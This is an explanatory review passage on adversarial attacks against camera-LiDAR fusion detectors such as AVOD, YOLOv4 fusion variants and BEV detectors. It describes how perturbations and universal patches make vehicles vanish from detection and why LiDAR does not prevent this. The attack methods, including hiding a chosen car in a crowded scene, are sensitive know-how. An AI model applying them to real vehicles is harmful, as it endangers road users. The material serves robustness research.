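The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish, and as printed it has no limit on the number of rounds, though any real run needs one. The perturbed image passes through the first stage again in each round, so the proposals can shift, and a box that didn't exist in the clean image may appear on the car partway through. Because the attacker takes a fresh list every round, the attack can respond to such a box when it reaches the top, whereas an attack that fixed its set of boxes at the start would miss it.

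The low threshold of 0.1 makes the attack harder. In the fourth row of the table, the highest score is 0.44, so the attack would already have succeeded at a threshold of 0.5, but the detector still reports the car at 0.1.

### Hiding one car and leaving the others

When the scene contains several cars, always attacking the highest-scoring box eventually hides all of them if the attack continues, because once one car disappears, the highest-scoring box belongs to another. An attacker who wants to hide only the car directly ahead needs a different version of the attack.

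Park, Chen and Mao's solution is to apply a mask and attack the k highest-scoring boxes together. They don't explain how the mask works, but it presumably confines the perturbation to the area around the chosen object by setting δ to zero everywhere else.

To hide a chosen car in a crowded scene, the attacker needs a mask and a k large enough for the target's box to be among those selected. Suppose the final list contains three cars with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, and the attacker wants to hide the third. With k = 1, the algorithm would try to lower only the 0.98 score. The mask prevents it from changing that car's pixels, so the score would barely move and the algorithm would never get to the third car. With k = 3, the algorithm minimises the sum of all three scores. The pixels inside the mask have a strong effect on the third car's score and little effect on the other two, so minimising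 the sum mostly lowers the third.

A perturbation on one car can also affect another car close to it or partly behind it, because the feature extractor combines information from neighbouring pixels.

### The test on 119 vehicles

For the 2020 experiment, Park, Chen and Mao trained AVOD to detect vehicles until it matched the published results, with an AP of about 73%. They then ran the attack on randomly selected KITTI samples in which the detector had found 119 vehicles. The attack made 113 of them disappear.

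The paper's counts are inconsistent. The main text gives 27 samples and 113 successes, while the abstract gives 28 samples and reports success against "133 of those images", which is more than the number of images or vehicles in the test. The stated success rate of 94.92% is also slightly off, since 113 out of 119 is 94.96% (112 out of 118 would give 94.92%). A later test of a defence was supposed to cover all the successful examples but included only 81. The most plausible result is 113 out of 119, because it appears with the description of the experiment and nearly matches the stated percentage. Even so, a sample of 119 vehicles leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, and vehicles from the same image aren't independent tests.

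Park, Chen and Mao also checked whether nearby vehicles are harder to hide than distant ones. They used size in the image as a stand-in for distance:

| Group | Area in the image |
|---|---|
| Background | under 3,000 pixels |
| Middle ground | 3,000 to 40,000 pixels |
| Foreground | over 40,000 pixels |

Foreground vehicles needed a larger total change, measured by the L2 norm. When Park, Chen and Mao divided the L2 norm by the vehicle's area, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

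If the L2 norm divided by vehicle area is the same for small and large vehicles, the attack needs larger changes at each pixel on the large ones. If an attack changes every colour value on a vehicle by the same amount r, and the vehicle covers A pixels with three colour values each, the L2 norm is r · √(3A). Dividing by A gives r · √3 / √A, so r has to grow with the square root of the area for the result to stay constant. A vehicle of 40,000 pixels would then need changes about 3.7 times as large at each pixel as one of 3,000 pixels. Dividing by the square root of the area would have been the better way to compare the groups.

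The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the groups are alike, because with 119 vehicles spread over three groups, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Park, Chen and Mao don't report how large the changes were in any group, so their success rate can't be compared with that of an attack under a fixed bound ε.

### Making an object appear

Park and colleagues found in 2021 that an altered image can also make AVOD report objects that aren't there. Park, Chen and Mao suggested in 2020, based on preliminary tests, that making an object appear may be harder than making one disappear.

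In AVOD, LiDAR limits where an attacker can create a false car. The detector discards anchors without LiDAR points, so an attacker who controls only the image has to start from a proposal on something the laser hit, such as the road surface or a bush. The LiDAR features there don't look like those of a car, and the image features have to outweigh them. Without this constraint, creating a car might seem easier than hiding one, because it takes only one box above the threshold, whereas hiding a car requires pushing every box on it below the threshold.

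That explanation makes it hard to see why 113 of the 119 vehicles in the 2020 test disappeared, since the LiDAR features of a real car should resist the attack in the same way. The result is especially surprising because Park, Chen and Mao's tests with masked and swapped inputs indicate that AVOD relies more on LiDAR than on the image.

### One patch for many vehicles

The raw-pixel attack computes a new perturbation for every image. Park and colleagues also trained a universal patch, a single pattern meant to hide any vehicle that carries it.

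Attackers usually train such a patch with a method called expectation over transformation. They paste the patch onto an object, create many versions of the picture with different rotations, sizes or lighting, and adjust the patch to work well on average across them. This is easy with a camera alone, because software can rotate or shrink a picture of a car, but a fused detector also needs LiDAR points that change to match, and Park, Chen and Mao found it very difficult to alter them correctly.

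Their solution was to replace the artificial versions with different real vehicles from KITTI. These already show cars at many angles and distances, and each comes with a genuine LiDAR scan. In outline, the training looks for a patch p that minimises:

sum over vehicles i of ( sum over b in B_i of s_b(x_i with p pasted on vehicle i) )

B_i is the set of boxes around vehicle i, and x_i is the image that contains it. AVOD's code can't process several samples at once, so training must take the vehicles one at a time. Park, Chen and Mao described this method in 2020 and called the early results promising, but gave no success rate. In 2021, Park and colleagues found the detector vulnerable to image-only attacks, including a universal patch.

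The raw-pixel attack can fit its changes to the car, background and lighting in one image, but a universal patch has to work on different vehicles, such as white vans and dark hatchbacks. The attacker can prepare a universal patch in advance, without knowing what the camera will see.

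## Why LiDAR does not guarantee that the object is still found

The raw-pixel attack on AVOD leaves the LiDAR scan exactly as the sensor recorded it, so it seems that the scan should protect the car. The argument goes like this:

1. After the attack, the LiDAR scan still contains the points that outline the car.
2. The detector uses the LiDAR scan.
3. Therefore, the detector still reports the car.

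Both premises are true of AVOD, yet the attack kept it from detecting most of the attacked cars. The conclusion follows only if the detector reports a car whenever the LiDAR points are good enough to show one, regardless of the image. That depends on how the detector combines data from its sensors.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual assumption behind relying on redundant sensors, which is that if an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, there is always some possible fusion algorithm that can rely on the intact one. Even if that is true, a given car may not run such an algorithm.

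In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) note that adding a sensor never reduces the information available about a scene. They show that a network can have all this information, make no errors on clean data, and still fail when one sensor is wrong.

### The argument in each kind of fusion

In a cascade, LiDAR cannot recover a car that the image detector misses. For this reason, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models*, call the image stage the bottleneck of these systems. Adding a second sensor in a cascade can even increase the number of missed cars, because both stages have to detect each car. If each stage independently missed 10% of cars, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

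Decision-level fusion can miss far fewer cars. If the merging rule accepts a box from either detector, the same two error rates give 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% missed cars. An attack on the image alone leaves the LiDAR detector's box in place. But this rule also accepts false boxes from either detector. Requiring both boxes avoids many of those, but it brings the share of missed cars back to 19%.

An intact LiDAR detector might override the camera, so Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors. They targeted Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source self-driving systems that use hand-written rules to merge the outputs of separate camera and LiDAR detectors. A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects LiDAR, so they changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors. They started from a computer model of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car and moved its surface points by up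 to 2 cm in each dimension, using gradients to lower both detectors' scores.

Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered it. Across four pairings of camera and LiDAR detectors, with 100 KITTI scenes for each object, between 91% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. Random changes of a similar average size to the cone's shape succeeded only 8% of the time.

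This result shows that redundancy fails when a single object fools both sensors, which is a different threat from altering the camera image. Cao and colleagues left networks that fuse the sensor data themselves, such as AVOD, for later work.

Feature-level fusion produces no separate LiDAR result, so altered image features change the only detection score. Kim and Ghosh suspect that averaging the features, as AVOD does, adds to the risk. Averaging combines each image feature channel with the same-numbered LiDAR feature channel, as if the two carried the same information.

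How far the image can lower AVOD's score while the LiDAR features stay intact depends on what the network learned. Park and colleagues ran two kinds of test to find out.

### Swapped and masked inputs

In 2020, Park, Chen and Mao tested AVOD with 30 samples, pairing the image from one KITTI sample with the LiDAR scan from another. AVOD placed correct boxes on 81 of the 107 objects in the LiDAR scans (76%). It also produced seven boxes that matched nothing in the scans, only two of which matched a vehicle in the image.

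In 2021, Park and colleagues repeated the test with all 360,000 pairings of 600 images and 600 scans, and 91% of boxes followed the LiDAR. The team also reported that 19% of the detected boxes matched no real object. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they must be shares of different totals, probably the objects in the scans and the boxes that AVOD output.

The swap may understate the conflict between the sensors. KITTI's images mostly show roads with vehicles, so a borrowed image will sometimes have a car in roughly the right place.

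The other test removes one input altogether. Park, Chen and Mao filled the image with a single value, or set the LiDAR input to zero, and averaged the results over five AVOD models:

| Input | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal image and LiDAR | 72.76 |
| Image filled with 0 (black) | 59.52 |
| Image filled with 125 (grey) | 40.08 |
| Image filled with 255 (white) | 25.11 |
| LiDAR filled with 0 | 0.002 |

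Park, Chen and Mao conclude that AVOD relies more on LiDAR. The differences between the three image fills deserve more attention than they give them. A uniform image contains no information about cars, whatever its shade. If AVOD lost only information when the image went blank, all three fills should have cost it about the same. Instead, black cost 13 points and white cost 48. The LiDAR scans were identical in both cases, and the black image shows that they can support an AP of 59.52%. Replacing black with white removed more than half of that, so image features can actively undo detections that the LiDAR data would otherwise support. (Some of the drop may come from false or misplaced boxes, which also lower AP.)

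Part of the drop in AP to 0.002 without LiDAR probably comes from AVOD's rule of discarding anchors that contain no LiDAR points, so the drop doesn't prove that the network relies almost entirely on LiDAR. An empty scan leaves no anchors and therefore no boxes, no matter what the network could have detected from the image. The AP isn't zero, which suggests that a few anchors remained, perhaps because the researchers blanked the LiDAR map after AVOD had selected its anchors.

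The scoring also matters, because a car counts as found only if the 3D IoU exceeds 0.7, which is very hard to achieve without measuring distance. Ku and colleagues compared AVOD with Deep3DBox, which estimates 3D boxes from a single image. For cars of moderate difficulty, Deep3DBox had an AP of 4.09%, compared with 74.44% for AVOD. A very low score without LiDAR is therefore normal for this benchmark and doesn't show that the image has little influence when LiDAR is present.

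Even so, the swap test is good evidence that AVOD usually follows the LiDAR. Park and colleagues still hid 94.17% of vehicles by changing only the image. They call the image an "Achilles' heel" because detection relies mostly on LiDAR, but an attacker can override it through the image. The phrase describes the result well but doesn't explain how an input that usually has little effect on detection can have such a large effect in an attack.

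### A linear model of two sensors

Kim and Ghosh offer a model of fusion that is simple enough to work through by hand. The correct answer y depends on three quantities. Only the camera measures z₁, such as colour, and only the LiDAR measures z₂, such as depth. Both sensors measure z₃, which could be anything that indicates an object is present. With fixed weights c₁, c₂ and c₃:

y = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃

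The fused model receives z₃ twice, once from each sensor, and can divide the weight c₃ between the two copies. If the camera's copy gets a weight of Δ, the LiDAR's copy gets the rest:

f = (c₁z₁ + Δz₃) + (c₂z₂ + (c₃ − Δ)z₃)

On clean data, both copies of z₃ are equal, so Δ cancels out and f equals y for any Δ. Training on clean data therefore does not favor an even split over an uneven one.

The split matters once a sensor is wrong. Suppose noise adds n₁ to the camera's z₁ and n₃ to its copy of z₃, while the LiDAR stays correct. Subtracting y from f leaves an error of:

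|c₁n₁ + Δn₃|

If the noise affects the LiDAR instead, adding n₂ to z₂ and n₃ to its copy of z₃, the error is:

|c₂n₂ + (c₃ − Δ)n₃|

Let c₁ = c₂ = 1, c₃ = 10 and Δ = 1, so that the model takes most of the shared information from LiDAR, and let every noise term be 0.1. Camera noise then causes an error of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while LiDAR noise causes an error of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. If the model took the shared information equally from both sensors (Δ = 5), noise in either one would cause an error of 0.6.

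The model shows that a second sensor does not automatically make up for a faulty one. But it doesn't by itself explain what happened to AVOD, because it predicts that corrupting the less-used sensor does less damage. If AVOD takes most of its information from LiDAR, as the swap test suggests, a corrupted image should do little harm.

That prediction depends on the noise being equal for both sensors. To cause an error of 1.0 through the camera, n₁ and n₃ would each have to be 0.5, five times the noise in the LiDAR. An attacker might manage that if small changes to many pixels can shift the camera's z₁ and z₃ a long way. The model doesn't include pixels, so we can't use it to determine whether they can.

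### Average reliance and worst-case sensitivity

To include the pixels, suppose that a car's score is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the image, with a weight of w_i for pixel value i. Under a bound ε on the L-infinity norm, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, as in the fast gradient sign method. The largest possible drop is therefore:

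ε · sum over i of |w_i|

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, each with a weight of 0.00001 or −0.00001, and the attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The absolute weights add up to 10, so the attacker can lower the score by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Even changing a single value from 0 to 1 would change the score by only 0.00001.

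Random changes of the same size change the score far less because most of them cancel out. If a coin flip decides whether each value rises or falls by 0.02, the typical change in the score is 0.02 × 0.00001 × √1,000,000 = 0.0002, a thousandth of the change the attacker achieves.

Suppose a LiDAR scan also contributes 0.6 to the car's score, and the detection threshold is 0.5. Suppose too that half the image weights are positive and half are negative, so their effects roughly cancel for most ordinary images and the image contributes almost nothing. A researcher who swapped one ordinary image for another would see the score hardly change and correctly conclude that the detector follows the LiDAR. The attacker can still subtract 0.2 by altering the image, which lowers the score to 0.4 and hides the car.

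A swap test measures average reliance, which is how much the output depends on the image when the image wasn't chosen to cause errors. An attack exploits worst-case sensitivity, which can be large even when average reliance is small. AVOD isn't linear, and neighbouring pixels in a real photograph tend to be alike, so ordinary images would change a real score more than they do in the example. The example shows only that the swap test and attack results are compatible.

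Kim and Ghosh's measurements on AVOD support the same conclusion. They added random noise to one sensor at a time, with a standard deviation of about 191 for pixel values (on a 0-to-255 scale) and 0.15 metres for the coordinates of LiDAR points. On clean data, AVOD had an AP of 72.74% for cars of moderate difficulty. Noise lowered this to 41.84% for the more sensitive sensor and to about 64% for the other. They don't say in their main results which sensor was which, so AVOD's AP under extremely heavy image noise was either 41.84% or about 64%. AP and the share of hidden cars are different measures, but it is still striking that Park and colleagues hid nearly all the vehicles in their test with a perturbation designed to be hard to notice.

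### Which sensor carried the attack in other detectors

Two research groups have compared the sensors in detectors other than AVOD by placing a specially designed object on a car's roof in simulation. The object appears in both the image and the LiDAR scan, and its colours don't have to stay close to the original pixels, so these aren't raw-pixel attacks. The attacker also has to design one object that works on many cars. But researchers can design the object's colours to fool the image branch, its shape to fool the LiDAR branch, or both, and see which works best.

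In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a detector that projects image features into 3D space and fuses them with LiDAR features. They used KITTI and XENITH, a larger dataset recorded in North American cities. When they targeted only one sensor, they still rendered the object into both inputs but blocked the gradient from the other sensor's branch.

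*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) compared F-PointNet, which is a cascade, with EPNet, which adds image features to LiDAR points at several stages of the network. The table gives the percentage of previously detected cars that each detector missed once the object was on the roof. The control was a randomly shaped and coloured object for MMF and a plain grey sphere for F-PointNet and EPNet.

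| Sensor targeted | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet, KITTI | F-PointNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.68 | 5.06 | 5.45 | 24.39 |
| LiDAR | 7.99 | 9.52 | 5.91 | 34.24 |
| Image | 26.06 | 42.81 | 48.64 | 42.8 |
| Both | 32.76 | 43.15 | 63.19 | 55.60 |

MMF and EPNet both fuse features, and the attacks on them worked mainly through the image. Targeting LiDAR alone hid few more cars than the control did, whereas targeting the image alone hid between a quarter and a half of them. Both research groups attribute this to fragile image features. Because both required an IoU above 0.7 for a match, these figures may include some cars that the detector still reported in slightly the wrong place.

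Tu and colleagues compared MMF with a detector that used only LiDAR. An object designed to fool the LiDAR-only detector hid 31.85% of cars on KITTI and 23.80% on XENITH. Adding the camera protected against attacks on LiDAR alone, cutting their success to 7.99% and 9.52%. But attacks on both sensors hid 32.76% and 43.15% of cars, so cars were about as easy to hide as with LiDAR alone on KITTI and much easier to hide on XENITH.

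Abdelfattah and colleagues make a similar comparison between EPNet and PointRCNN, a related detector that uses only LiDAR. An earlier attack on PointRCNN hid 32.3% of cars, about half the 63.19% hidden from EPNet, although the two attacks used different objects.

The results for the cascade are less clear. Even the plain sphere made F-PointNet miss 24.39% of cars, so much of its weakness does not come from adversarial design. Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on small regions that fit closely around a car and rarely included anything on a roof. In their study of the cascade alone, attacking the LiDAR stage lowered the AP for easy cars from 85.66% to 37.36%, while attacking the image stage lowered it only to 51.85%. For cars of moderate difficulty, the two attacks did almost equal damage. The attack on the LiDAR stage alone used perfect 2D boxes, so its results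 exclude any misses by the image detector.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the same imbalance between cameras and radar. It tested five fused models with eight ways of altering the camera image and three ways of altering the radar points. Moderate changes to the image severely reduced object detection, while changes to the radar did much less harm. It is hard to know how much of that gap comes from the sensors and how much from how strong the researchers made each change. Kim and Ghosh faced the same difficulty with LiDAR, because there is no obvious way to decide how much noise on a pixel equals a given shift of a point in space.

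## YOLOv4 with LiDAR added early or late

Tu and colleagues measured how adding a camera affects a LiDAR-only detector. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead added LiDAR to a camera-only detector and tested whether this made attacks on the image harder. When an attack altered only one sensor's data, their fused detectors usually held up better than single-sensor detectors. This seems at first to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, who hid 94% of vehicles from AVOD by changing only the image.

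### Four detectors built from one

A fair test needs detectors that differ in little besides their sensors. This is difficult in 3D because camera-only detectors such as Deep3DBox score so low before any attack that an attack can barely lower their scores. Camera-only detectors are competitive before an attack in 2D, where the score doesn't depend on distance. Wang and colleagues worked in 2D and built their main models on YOLOv4, a one-stage detector.

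YOLOv4 takes a grid of pixels as input, but a LiDAR scan is a list of points in space. Software therefore projects each point onto the pixel where the camera would see it. The scan has far fewer points than the photograph has pixels, so interpolation fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring points. This produces two extra channels with the same height and width as the photograph, giving each pixel five values instead of the usual three for colour.

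The early-fusion model feeds all five channels into one network, which can mix colour and depth from its first layer. The late-fusion model has one feature extractor for the image and another for the depth channels, and joins their outputs before its last layers predict the boxes. This isn't decision-level fusion, because the outputs are joined inside the network. The other two models each use a single sensor.

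On a test set of 202 frames from Waymo's driving dataset, the unattacked models scored as follows:

| Model | Input | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Image and depth, joined at the input | 0.361 |
| Late fusion | Image and depth, joined as features | 0.350 |
| Image only | Three colour channels | 0.322 |
| Depth only | Two LiDAR channels | 0.238 |

The depth-only model reaches about two thirds of the early-fusion model's mAP, so the LiDAR channels contain a lot of information that a fused detector could use when the image is misleading. The difference of 0.011 between early and late fusion is small for a test on 202 frames.

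### An attack that maximises box errors

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the following:

maximise L(x + M · δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the image, y is the set of annotated boxes and L is a loss that grows as the detector's output gets worse. The mask M equals 1 where the attacker may change pixels and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues solve this with projected gradient descent, the same many-step sign method that TOG-vanishing uses, except that each step raises the loss instead of lowering it.

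The full-image attack sets the mask M to 1 everywhere, while the car-box attack sets it to 1 only inside the boxes around cars. Any perturbation allowed in the car-box attack is also allowed in the full-image attack at the same ε, so the full-image attack should do at least as much damage if the optimiser works well. A black-box version computes δ on one model, such as the image-only detector, and adds it unchanged to the input of another. The LiDAR attack shifts points by a limited distance, either across the whole scan or only on cars.

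L is the box-regression loss, the part of the training loss that penalises errors in a box's position and size. The attack's objective therefore rewards moving and stretching boxes. It doesn't directly reward lowering objectness, which TOG-vanishing targets to make objects disappear.

If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall, and the attack shifts a matching predicted box 40 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 7,000, for an IoU of 0.43. Under the common requirement of 0.5, the evaluator counts the car as missed and the predicted box as a false positive, although the detector still reports a car there, perhaps as confidently as before. Some boxes probably vanish as well, because the network computes position and objectness from shared features. The drop in mAP combines both outcomes, so it can't be used to calculate how many cars disappeared.

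### Fused detectors lose less to image attacks

Under image attacks with the same ε, the fused models usually kept a higher mAP than the image-only model. Early fusion was more robust than late fusion when the models had no adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO experiments on KITTI and reached mostly the same conclusions, so the advantage isn't specific to Waymo's data.

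Part of the fused models' advantage exists before the attack, when they score 0.028 and 0.039 higher than the image-only model. They would keep these leads if the attack lowered every model's score by the same amount. Only a wider lead would suggest that the LiDAR data makes the detector harder to attack, and even then some of the lead could come from better-placed boxes on cars that both detectors still report.

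In these YOLO models, the image input was more vulnerable than the LiDAR input. Perturbations transferred from another model did less damage to the image input than those computed on the target itself. Neither kind did much damage to the LiDAR input, so the two hardly differed.

On KITTI, attacks on the LiDAR data barely affected the early-fusion model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it used LiDAR even less than it did on Waymo. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the main result, that LiDAR protects the detector by supplying correct evidence about the car, because a detector that ignores its LiDAR channels can't get much protection from them. Perhaps the channels matter more when the image is corrupted, or perhaps training on five channels changes what the network learns from the three image channels. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

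### An earlier version with the opposite ranking

Wang and colleagues measured disappearance much more directly in the first version of the study, from 2020. They attacked the objectness score of fused YOLO detectors on 66 KITTI test scenes with a car in front of the camera. An attack succeeded only if the predicted car box had an IoU below 0.1 with the real one, so a displaced box that still covered a fair part of the car counted as a failure.

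They also disabled each sensor in turn, which allows a comparison between corrupting an input and removing it:

| Condition | Early fusion: cars missed (%) | Early fusion: AP (%) | Late fusion: cars missed (%) | Late fusion: AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 0 | 60.7 | 0 | 60.3 |
| Image attacked | 92.2 | 0.5 | 74.9 | 6.8 |
| LiDAR attacked | 0 | 60.5 | 0 | 60.3 |
| Both attacked | 91.8 | 0.6 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
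| Image disabled | 100 | 0.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| LiDAR disabled | 0 | 60.6 | 0 | 34.5 |

Image attacks hid the car from both detectors in most scenes, and LiDAR attacks never did. Disabling LiDAR lowered the early-fusion detector's AP by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it was close to a camera-only detector despite its two extra input channels. The late-fusion detector did use its LiDAR data, since disabling LiDAR reduced its AP by almost 26 points, but the image attack still hid the car about three times out of four.

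A low AP doesn't by itself show that a disappearance attack succeeded. With its image disabled, the late-fusion detector fell to 5.5% AP, about as low as under the image attack, but it didn't miss a single car. It reported ten times as many boxes as normal, presumably enough that one of them always overlapped the car.

Late fusion resisted image attacks better than early fusion in the 2020 version, but worse in the 2022 version. The dataset probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the later YOLO results on KITTI mostly matched those on Waymo. The attack loss is a more likely explanation. The 2020 attack tried to remove the car from the output, while the 2022 attack tried to misplace its box, and a design that resists one may not resist the other. But the models also changed between versions, so this is still a guess. The 2020 figures are more relevant to disappearance attacks, though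 they come from far fewer scenes and a simpler task.

### Which sensor the detector relies on

The YOLO models depended almost entirely on the image. Park and colleagues found the opposite in AVOD with their swap test, and they attributed the contradiction with the 2020 results to the models. They argue that a YOLO detector with a LiDAR feature extractor attached combines existing parts and is not a proper fusion model designed for 3D detection. As evidence, they compare the combined model's AP of 60.3 with AVOD's 71.88.

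AVOD's number is for 3D boxes on KITTI's test server, while the other is for a YOLO detector's 2D boxes in the image. Predicting 2D boxes is generally easier, so the comparison may even favor the YOLO model.

The objection is stronger against the early-fusion detector than the late-fusion one. If disabling LiDAR changes a detector's AP by 0.1 points, we learn little about whether LiDAR can protect a car by attacking that detector. But the late-fusion detector clearly depended on LiDAR and was vulnerable anyway.

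The 2022 version partly settles the matter because it includes attacks on AVOD itself, where the LiDAR input was even more vulnerable than the image. Park and colleagues likewise remark that attacking AVOD through LiDAR alone is easier, and they chose the image partly to make their attacker weaker. The two groups disagree less about AVOD than about how far a result on one design applies to another.

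Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason is how each detector stores the LiDAR points. AVOD's bird's-eye-view map preserves the displacement of every point. Its cells are 0.1 metres wide, so if an attacker moves a point 0.3 metres further away, it lands three cells from where it was. In the YOLO models, the same point would still project to nearly the same pixel. If it was 20 metres away, its depth value would change from 20 to 20.3, and interpolation would blend that value with its neighbours. This smoothing reduces how much an attacker can change the detector's input by moving points slightly.

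This may explain why attacks on LiDAR succeed against one design and fail against the other. It doesn't explain why the early-fusion model performed almost as well with no LiDAR data, which depends on what the network learned to use. A YOLO network can find cars well from colour alone, so training may have done little to make it use the two added channels. AVOD, by contrast, has to place a box in 3D space, and the image is a poor guide to distance.

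### How greater robustness fits with 94% success

Wang and colleagues find that a fused detector usually does better than a camera-only one when the perturbation is held to the same ε. Park and colleagues report absolute success rates for an attack that kept distortion as low as it could but had no fixed limit. It hid 94.17% of 10,920 vehicles and 97.11% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists in 3,000 KITTI samples.

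An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that five cars vanish from a camera-only detector when ε reaches 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and from a fused detector when it reaches 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. With ε fixed at 2, the attack hides three cars from the camera-only detector and one from the fused detector. The fused detector is more robust whenever the limit on ε is at least 1 and below 9. An attacker with no fixed limit can raise ε until each car vanishes, and so hides all five from both detectors.

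The 2020 experiments show the same pattern in real detectors. Late fusion resisted the image attack better than a camera-only model, but with a larger ε the AP of all the detectors fell almost to zero. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, whose experiments include object detection on KITTI, similarly concludes that multimodal models are not inherently robust to an attack on one input.

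The published figures don't show where the AVOD attack falls on the ε scale. Park and colleagues report a median L2 distortion of roughly 0.28 per pixel but don't give the scale of the pixel values. If this is the L2 size of the change at a typical pixel, spread evenly over its three colour values, each value changes by about 0.16. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is far below the limit of 8 that many attacks use. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is equivalent to a change of about 41 out of 255, which would be easy to see. The 0 to 255 scale is more likely, because the stated aim was to make the attack hard to notice.

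Even if the scale were settled, we could not tell from the 94% how much LiDAR protected AVOD, because Park and colleagues tested only AVOD. Measuring that protection would require running the same attack on a camera-only counterpart and comparing how much distortion it took to make each detector miss the cars.

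## Pixel attacks on 3D detectors that build a bird's-eye view

AVOD uses one camera and gets its bird's-eye view from LiDAR. Many newer detectors for nuScenes take images from six cameras covering 360 degrees around the car and build a bird's-eye view from those images, with or without another sensor. Two studies from 2023 tested small perturbations on such detectors. One ran the same attack on camera-only and camera-LiDAR models, a comparison nobody had made for AVOD.

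### From six images to one map

Because a camera doesn't measure distance, Philion and Fidler keep several distances open at once in *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020). A network computes a feature c for each pixel and gives each of a fixed set of depths d a weight α_d, with the weights adding up to 1. It then places a scaled copy of the feature at every depth:

c_d = α_d · c

The software uses each camera's position and direction to place every copy at a specific point in space. The network adds up all the copies that fall into the same cell of a grid on the ground, whichever camera they came from, and detects objects from that grid.

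Suppose a pixel lies on a car 20 metres away, its feature has a strength of 5, and there are only three possible depths. The table shows how much evidence for a car reaches each cell:

| Case | Depth weights | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong depth | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Uncertain depth | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
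| Feature weakened to 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With the wrong depth, the detector will probably still report a car, but 10 metres too far away. nuScenes allows an error of at most 4 metres, so the evaluation records a missed car and a false detection. In the last two rows, no cell has strong evidence, and the car may really disappear. A perturbation can cause any of these errors because the network computes both the features and the depth weights from the image.

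BEVDet builds its map this way. BEVDepth does too, but it also uses LiDAR measurements during training to correct its depth estimates. BEVFormer works in the opposite direction, projecting each grid cell's position into the images and using attention to collect the features there. This avoids estimating depth, but cells along the same line of sight use many of the same image features, so one corrupted feature can affect several cells. DETR3D has no grid. It computes a point in space from each query and collects the features where that point projects into the images.

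### Attacks on class and attacks on position

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked 17 versions of these and similar camera-only detectors. Their main pixel attack starts from random noise and takes between 1 and 50 sign steps of 0.1, with ε = 5, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel value needs about 50 steps in the same direction to reach that bound, so a 10-step attack is fainter than a 50-step one.

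They used two losses. The classification loss rewards errors in the class scores of boxes that match real objects. The localisation loss rewards errors in position, heading and velocity. Neither asks for disappearance, but the classification loss comes closer, since lowering the score of the correct class is one way to raise it. (Raising the score of a wrong class is another.)

Besides mAP, nuScenes papers report the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it is mAP, and the other half depends on five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as "parked":

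NDS = ( 5 · mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error)) ) / 10

The evaluator measures these errors only on boxes that match a real object, so a detector that misses nearly everything can still score points on the few objects it finds. Under AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, DETR3D had an mAP of 5.2% but an NDS of 13.7%, of which only 2.6 points came from mAP.

The next table gives results for six of the detectors, averaged over the different numbers of steps. FCOS3D and PGD-Det predict 3D boxes from each image separately, without a shared map. The "PGD" in PGD-Det refers to a depth estimation method, not projected gradient descent. The clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset, so the drops are approximate.

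| Detector | Clean mAP / NDS (%) | Classification attack, mAP / NDS (%) | Localisation attack, mAP / NDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1 / 39.5 | 8.6 / 15.4 | 5.2 / 11.0 |
| PGD-Det | 33.6 / 40.9 | 9.5 / 17.0 | 6.9 / 11.1 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | 30.2 / 38.6 | 5.6 / 11.2 | 10.6 / 14.1 |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | 33.8 / 41.7 | 7.3 / 14.4 | 14.6 / 16.9 |
| DETR3D, class-balanced training | 34.9 / 43.4 | 7.7 / 19.2 | 15.4 / 18.7 |
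| BEVFormer-Base, single frame | 34.6 / 41.3 | 6.2 / 15.6 | 8.9 / 13.9 |

BEVDet and BEVDepth withstood attacks on position better than FCOS3D and PGD-Det did, but they were no better against attacks on class. The result for class attacks matters more for disappearance.

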